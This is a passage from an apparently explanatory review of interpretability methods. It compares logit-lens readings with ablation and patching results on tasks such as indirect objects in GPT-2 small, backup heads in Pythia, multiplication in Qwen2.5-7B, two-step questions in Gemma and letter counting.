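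Direct logit attribution measures head 0.2's full contribution separately from the negative contribution of the erasing heads. On ordinary text, the two were anti-correlated (r = −0.702). The best-fitting line had a slope of −0.613, so the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's apparent effect on the difference in logits between the model's top two tokens.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts for which the attribution would be misleading. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". Attribution credits head 0.2 with favouring "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its attribution stayed the same across 300 samples. In the same test, four other heads with high attributions, one for each prompt, lost most of that attribution.

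The example combines two problems. Head 0.2's support for "bottom" is part of its constant output, which attribution counts but mean ablation would leave in place, and later heads erase most of what the head writes. The replacement test measured the head's attribution rather than the model's final logits, so it shows only that the attribution doesn't depend on the prompt. The evidence for erasure comes from the projection ratios. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching, and they caution that they studied only one head in one small model.

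### Adjacent layers in newer models

Erasure also occurs in larger models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the cosine similarity between the outputs of adjacent layers was negative, about −0.2 on average and as low as −0.4. It should be zero or positive if layers only add new information or reinforce what is already there. The similarity was not negative between layers further apart. If two layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of what the first wrote.

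They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Much of the early work on attribution used GPT-2, so that work may overstate how long a layer's output persists in other models.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the second layer was responding to the first by multiplying the first layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 before passing the state to the second. The second layer's opposition increased almost linearly with the size of the contribution. When they removed the contribution completely, some layers, mostly early ones, wrote in its direction instead, partly restoring it. They note that this may be a separate mechanism, and that extreme factors create states that never occur in normal use.

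Using the next layer's Jacobian, Patrawala and colleagues found that this layer almost completely cancelled some of the strongest parts of the previous layer's output and reinforced others. They suggest that one layer outputs several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they haven't tested this directly.

A logit lens reading taken between two such layers therefore includes material that the next layer removes. The experiments measured directions in the residual stream rather than logits, so it is unclear how much this affects the reading. The opposition was also strongest in the first two-thirds of each model, while the MLP erasure in Chinchilla 7B acted on the top token in late layers, so the two may have different causes.

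### A gradual response or a switch

The erasure function $f=-x$ responds in proportion to $x$, while the takeover function switches on when $x$ is missing. An ordinary ablation tests only one replacement value, so it can't distinguish a gradual response from a switch. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the strength of the intervention.

They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single fact. In each model, they identified one or two neurons that together carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. For a statement $x$ and its partner $x'$, they set such a neuron's activation to

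$$a(\lambda)=m+\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(a(x)-a(x')\big), \qquad m=\frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2}.$$

At $\lambda=1$ the neuron has its normal value, at $\lambda=0$ it doesn't distinguish true from false, and at $\lambda=-1$ it has its partner's value. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, zero ablation on the true statement corresponds to $\lambda=-2$, which reverses and doubles the neuron's signal instead of removing it.

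At each value of $\lambda$, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions supported the correct verdict. In the range from −1 to 1, a straight line described the contribution of 68 of them:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

Of the 68 components, 52 had a negative slope $\gamma_r$, so they supported the verdict more as the earlier signal weakened. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at $\lambda=\pm\tfrac12$ fairly well, with an out-of-sample $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that later components oppose the earlier signal all the time, and that an ablation reduces this opposition rather than causing them to react to damage. The normalisation scale accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked.

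The evidence favours a smooth response over a sudden switch, though other smooth curves could also fit so few points. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because those directions promote or suppress words related to truth, and they tested mainly one task, so the evidence doesn't show that most later components are counterweights in general.

A component can also have a negative slope without opposing the answer in the normal run. With $\mathrm{own}_r=0.5$ and $\gamma_r=-0.5$, it contributes nothing at $\lambda=1$ and 0.5 at $\lambda=0$. Tested alone, it would look like a backup that is inactive until needed, although its contribution grows gradually as $\lambda$ falls.

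### Holding responding heads at their normal values

By holding only some later components at their normal values, a researcher can find out which reactions protect the answer. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, did this on the indirect object task with six Pythia models. They zeroed heads that retrieve the correct name from the prompt and divided the consequences into four parts:

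$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

Here $H$ is the fall in the logit difference between the two names, and $D$ is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lost. $R$ is the change in suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of the predicted name. $B$ is the change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation.

The researchers aimed for a drop of about 0.8 logits in every model. They then repeated the ablation twice, first with the responding backup heads held at their normal outputs at the final position, then with the suppression heads held as well.

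| Model | Contribution lost | Harm with normal responses | Harm with backup heads held | Harm with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

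The three smaller models more than made up for the loss, but the three larger ones restored only a third to a half of it. An ablation effect near zero in a small model therefore doesn't predict the effect of similar damage in a larger one. These results cover one task and one trained model of each size, so they don't establish a general scaling law.

Pythia-12B also shows why a net response can be misleading. After the ablation, the direct contributions of its undamaged heads, excluding the suppression heads, rose by only 0.07 logits in total, but preventing 34 of these heads from responding increased the harm by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that other heads may change in the opposite direction and partly cancel the response of these 34 in the total. The 34 heads also affect later components, and their direct contributions don't include those effects.

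Holding selected heads does not measure a direct effect, because the rest of the model can still respond. In the three largest models, and very slightly in Pythia-1B, the harm with both groups held exceeded the contribution lost, so the components left free to respond must have made the damage worse overall.

Gupta and colleagues also used the logit lens on the undamaged models. In the four smaller ones, the correct name's lead over the other name rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell. They suggest that suppression heads correct this overshoot and so can reduce their suppression more after an ablation. But the overshoot disappeared when they compared the correct name with the average of all other tokens. Part of the fall came from recomputing the normalisation scale at each layer, so suppression can't explain all of it.

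### Ablating several components together

Joint ablation can find backups that single ablations miss. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), removing the three main heads that copy the name in GPT-2 small changed the logit difference on the indirect object task, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

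Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which already form 10,296 pairs. Gong and colleagues instead start with a set $S$ of components known to matter and test every other component $u$ twice, once in the normal model and once with $S$ removed:

$$\delta_u=z-z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u\mid S}=z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}.$$

Subscripts on $z$ list the ablated components. The score is the size of $\delta_{u\mid S}$ minus the size of $\delta_u$. In the takeover example, with $x$ as $S$ and $f$ as $u$, the effect of removing $f$ grows from 0 to $u$, so the score is positive. In the erasure example, removing $f$ has an effect only when $x$ is present for it to cancel, so the score is negative. The sign therefore distinguishes a backup component from one that erases.

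The method ranked the known backup heads above most others, with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablation. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. To test whether any equally severe damage would expose the same heads, Gong and colleagues replaced $S$ with other sets of three heads at similar depths that did similar damage. The AUC fell to 0.40. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision model, in which compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

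The method needs a good initial set, and removing several components may push the model further from its normal states than removing one. It has still worked in eight models other than GPT-2, where adding the highest-scoring heads to an incomplete circuit gave better results than adding the same number of random heads.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for backup circuits in four models. It identified circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, removed them, and repeated the search on the remaining connections. It found no strong, compact backup in any of the models. This makes a simple replacement circuit less likely, but the search could have missed a backup spread over many weak connections.

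## Cases in which both methods were applied to the same computation

Researchers first found backup heads in a study of GPT-2 small that used readings and ablations on the same task. They have since compared the two kinds of method on multiplication, two-step factual questions and letter counting. In most of these cases, one of the methods would have led to a wrong conclusion if used alone, but which one varied from case to case.

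### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small solves the indirect object task. If a sentence says that John and Mary went somewhere together and that John then gave something away, the model should predict "Mary", the name that occurs only once, as the recipient. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the right name's logit exceeded the repeated name's by 3.56 on average and was higher in 99.3% of cases.

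"Interpretability in the Wild" looked for the heads that act directly on the output using path patching, a technique that lets a change travel only along chosen paths. It replaced one head's output at the last position with that head's output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, where no name is the obvious answer, and held all other heads at their normal outputs. The MLP layers and the final normalisation could still react, so this measures slightly more than the strictly direct effect. Replacing head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference a lot, while replacing 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

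Direct readings of the same heads agreed with the causal results. A head's attention to a name correlated with how far its output pointed along that name's row of the unembedding matrix (r > 0.81). Wang and colleagues also took the early hidden state of each name, passed it through a head's fixed value and output weights, and applied the unembedding. For the three supporting heads, which they called name movers, the name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The outputs of heads 10.7 and 11.10 point away from the names they attend to, so these heads are known as negative name movers.

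The logit lens gives a similar picture in *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens. The tutorial applies the lens at the last position of eight such prompts, after every attention and MLP layer. It uses the frozen final scale, so each change between readings is one layer's attribution. The lens showed no useful preference for the right name before layer 7. Almost all of the preference came from the attention part of layer 9, and layers 10 and 11 reduced it. From these readings alone, one would conclude that a few heads from layer 9 onwards do the task.

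The tutorial also used patching, which revealed an earlier stage of the computation. It paired each prompt with one that repeats the other name, which reverses the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.55, and copied single hidden states from the first run into the second. In early layers, copying the state at the repeated name restored nearly the whole difference. In later layers, copying the state at the last position did, with the change occurring in layers 7 and 8. The information that determines the answer therefore reached the last position before the lens showed much difference between the two names' logits. Patching individual heads identified 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, none of which had stood out in the attributions.

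Wang and colleagues had identified the same three heads, along with 7.3, and named them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, the repeated name. These heads affect the output mainly through the name movers. When path patching changed only their contribution to the name movers' queries (the vectors that determine where a head attends), the name movers attended more to the repeated name and the logit difference fell.

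In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues tested what the S-inhibition heads write by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which they had changed the identity of the repeated name, the position of its first mention, or both. In the table, "reversed" means that the signal points to the other name.

| Identity signal | Logit difference, original position signal | Logit difference, reversed position signal |
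|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The token and position signals both matter, but position matters more. This explains why the lens shows so little in layers 7 and 8. The S-inhibition heads there mostly supply the position of the name to avoid, which doesn't correspond to any token in the vocabulary. The name movers in layer 9 are the first heads to write much of the answer itself at the last position.

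Attribution would therefore have missed the S-inhibition heads, but ablation alone would have understated the role of the name movers. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They ran path patching again with those heads ablated and found that other heads, which had contributed little before, now contributed the most. The negative name movers also reduced the logit difference less, and head 10.7 increased it.

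Wang and colleagues called eight of the replacements backup name movers, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Before the ablation, only four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names, and the other two mainly to the repeated one. The eight heads therefore don't share one mechanism, and the label describes what they do after the ablation.

The two groups differ most clearly in a reduced model, in which Wang and colleagues kept only the 26 heads of their proposed circuit and replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. Removing the three name movers lowered this model's logit difference from 2.62 to 2.11, while removing the four S-inhibition heads lowered it to 0.24. Other figures in the paper imply a starting value of 3.10 instead of 2.62, but the contrast would remain. The heads with the highest attributions were thus much easier to do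 without than heads with little attribution.

Testing whether a circuit can do the task by itself would not have revealed the backup name movers. A smaller circuit without backup or negative name movers came within about 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. The smaller circuit's weakness appeared only when Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, because the full model then did much better than the circuit. The 26-head circuit passed most tests of this kind, but the gap reached 3.09 for sets of heads chosen to make it fail, so it is still incomplete.

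According to this account, the model relies on detecting which name is repeated, so repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence mentioned the already repeated name instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

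### Multiplication in Qwen2.5-7B

In the name task, the lens lagged because the earlier information was not a word. Informal experiments from 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar delay for digits, even though digits are in the vocabulary.

The experiments began with a natural language autoencoder, a different way of reading hidden states that researchers at Anthropic introduced in May 2026. One language model describes a hidden state in words, and another reconstructs the state from the description. An available autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B reads layer 20. As Qwen wrote the answer to 7 × 24 one digit at a time, the description at each step contained another arithmetic problem. Across the problems tested, the result given for that other problem had Qwen's digit in the right place in 90.5% of cases, compared with 15% after shuffling.

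At the same layer, the logit lens gave the digit a very low probability. Either the lens shows the digit only at a later layer than the one where Qwen computes it, or the describing model, which can do arithmetic itself, had finished the calculation. Qwen's mistakes are evidence against the second explanation. When Qwen wrote a wrong digit, the description suggested the same wrong digit in 88 of 137 cases and the correct one only once. But the describing model started as a copy of Qwen, so it could be making the same mistakes independently.

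Patching gave a more direct measure of timing. The experimenter averaged the hidden states from all problems whose answer has a certain digit in a certain place, then inserted this average at the point where the model was due to produce a digit of another problem's answer. Two variants used the average over problems with the same complete answer, or the states from a single problem. With all three, the inserted answer rarely appeared when the patch was at layer 20. Its probability rose over layers 22 to 24 and levelled off by layer 24, where the logit lens readout had barely started to change. Someone using only the logit lens would therefore conclude that the model works out the digit later than it does.

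The failure at layer 20 shows that the state there can't yet determine the output, though it may still contain information about the answer. The two numbers are still available at earlier positions, so later layers can recompute the original product and override the patch. Consistent with this, when the experimenter changed the digit in a description and inserted the reconstructed state, Qwen wrote the new digit in only about 5% of cases.

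A follow-up with trained linear classifiers shows the opposite error. At layer 20, a classifier predicted the digit with 50.8% accuracy and ranked it in the top three 90% of the time. But it was about as confident at layer 5, probably before Qwen had multiplied anything. It may have estimated the digit from information about the two numbers that attention had already moved to that position.

These results are less certain than those for GPT-2 because they come from quick tests on one model. They also do not show whether a lens with a suitable change of basis would detect the digit in layers 22 to 24.

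### Two-step questions in Gemma-3-4B-it

Zahedi and colleagues tested whether a model uses an intermediate answer everywhere a lens displays it. To name the capital of the state that Dallas is in, Gemma-3-4B-it could first retrieve Texas and then its capital, Austin. The test set had 46 questions about U.S. cities and their states, and 51 about cities elsewhere and their countries. The analysis covers only the questions that the model answered correctly, 25 from the first group and 30 from the second. In most of its errors, the model gave the intermediate answer, such as "Florida" for Tampa.

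On the U.S. questions, the J-lens showed the state both at the city's position and at the last position of the prompt, where the model has to produce the answer. At the last position, the state entered the J-lens's top five at a median layer of 23 and the capital at a median layer of 27. The state came first in 92% of cases. The obvious interpretation is that the last position receives "Texas" and turns it into "Austin".

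Zahedi and colleagues edited the hidden state at the city's position in layer 21, removing the J-lens direction for the old state and adding four times that amount of the direction for a new state. The model then named the new state's capital for 92% of 40 pairs. For countries, the same edit at layer 18 worked for 98%. Copying the whole hidden state from a prompt about another city worked about as often, and random edits never worked. Edits along the logit lens's directions worked for only 38% of state pairs and 25% of country pairs. Swapping the city along J-lens directions was also less effective (65% and 85%), so by these layers the answer depends more on the state or country than on the city's name.

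The same edit at the last position succeeded at most 8% of the time for states and 22% for countries. In the Dallas example, the model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the state at the city's position and doesn't use the copy at the last position.

The failed edit is weak evidence by itself. J-lens directions become similar to logit-lens directions near the output, so adding "California" at the last position in a late layer may directly make the model output that word. A stronger test copies the whole hidden state from a prompt about Oakland, including any information it contains about California. At the last position, copying had no effect until layer 25, although "Texas" was already readable there at layer 23. At the city's position, copying changed the answer up to layer 24 but not after. So in layers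 23 and 24, "Texas" was readable at the last position while the answer still depended on the city's position.

For cities outside the U.S., changing the country at the city's position redirected 98% of the answers, which wouldn't happen if the model could only recall a memorised capital for each city. The order of the J-lens readings alone would have been misleading, because in 77% of these questions the capital appeared at the last position no later than the country, as if the model had skipped the country. The model may have both routes, and such a large edit could strengthen the one through the country even if the model normally uses it less.

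### Letter counting

A reading can also suggest that a model had the right answer and then lost it. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that this happens on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 10,000 prompts, with 1, 2 and 3 equally common as the correct answer. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The base Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" most of the time, while the base Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

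The evidence that the count is encoded early comes from trained linear classifiers, not from the logit lens. At the last token of the word, the classifiers recovered the number of times a letter occurs with over 80% accuracy in most layers, including on words not in their training data. At the end of the prompt, where the model answers, their accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%. The classifiers could decode the count whether or not the model then answered correctly.

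The classifier results show that the models' hidden states contain information about spelling, but they don't establish Datta and colleagues' conclusion that the models often compute the correct answer internally. The researchers trained each classifier to count one particular letter, whereas the model has to work out from the prompt which letter to count. Adding up letters over the pieces of a word is also a linear operation, so a linear classifier could do part of the counting itself.

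The evidence for suppression comes from the logit lens. On prompts that the model got wrong, Datta and colleagues tracked the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the correct answer. This gap grew in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, they attributed about 9% of probability to attention in the final layer, 8% to the final MLP layer and 4% to the MLP layer before it. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the effect, about 7.5%, came from the final MLP layer.

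The gap between the probabilities of the wrong and correct answers can grow even if no layer suppresses the correct answer. Suppose the lens gives the model's eventual answer, "1", a probability of 0.02 and the correct answer, "2", a probability of 0.01. If the last layer then raises every digit's logit by the same amount, the probabilities might become 0.60 and 0.30. The gap grows from 0.01 to 0.30, although the correct answer is now 30 times as probable and the logit difference hasn't changed. The final gap will also always favour the wrong answer if the prompts were selected because the model got them wrong. The logit difference, which Datta and colleagues use for their patching experiments, would distinguish suppression from a general shift towards digits.

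In these experiments, the researchers changed the word, the letter or both, then copied activations from the original run into the altered run. They measured how much of the original preference for the correct count each copy restored. No single attention layer stood out as the one carrying letter information. Copying one late head in Qwen2.5-3B moved the preference 10–15% away from the correct count. (The paper places this head in the final layer but labels it layer 32, although the model has 36 layers.) Like the negative name movers in GPT-2, this head apparently lowers the preference for the answer that its input supports.

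This is evidence that at least one opposing component exists, but not that such components cause the models' errors. The patching used only prompts on which the model already preferred the correct count, while the lens readings came from prompts it got wrong. Datta and colleagues also consider patching less precise than the lens for isolating suppression. A more direct test would be to ablate the late components on the failed prompts and see whether the correct counts appear. For the result to support the causal claim, overall accuracy would have to rise clearly above a third, because a model that only stopped outputting "1" would gain on some prompts and lose on others.

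### Late, early and missing readings

In the first three tasks, the logit lens detected information at later layers than the interventions did, but for different reasons. In the name task, the earlier information was mostly a pointer to the name's position. For the digits in Qwen and the states in Gemma, the more likely reason is that the earlier representation didn't match the unembedding. Interventions at layer 21 using the J-lens's directions for the states redirected most answers, although the logit lens typically didn't show the state at the city's position until layer 22. Copying a whole hidden state can't distinguish a pointer from a word represented in a form that doesn't match the unembedding, because it transfers both. Wang and colleagues could separate position from identity only because they built donor sentences that changed one and kept the other.

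"Texas" at the last position in layer 23, the digits in the descriptions at layer 20 and the classifier's guesses at layer 5 could all be decoded before the state could determine the answer. Readings that come too early need a different check, which is to compare the first layer where the reading appears with the first layer where a patch works. The patch has to go into the same position as the reading, because the Dallas question gives opposite results at its two positions.

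The methods agreed best on components that write the answer directly, such as the name movers. But both methods can also underestimate the same components. In the name task, attributions to the MLP layers were small, and removing any one of them after the first did little harm. When Wang and colleagues removed all the layers after the first at once, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to −1.1, so the wrong name now had the higher logit.
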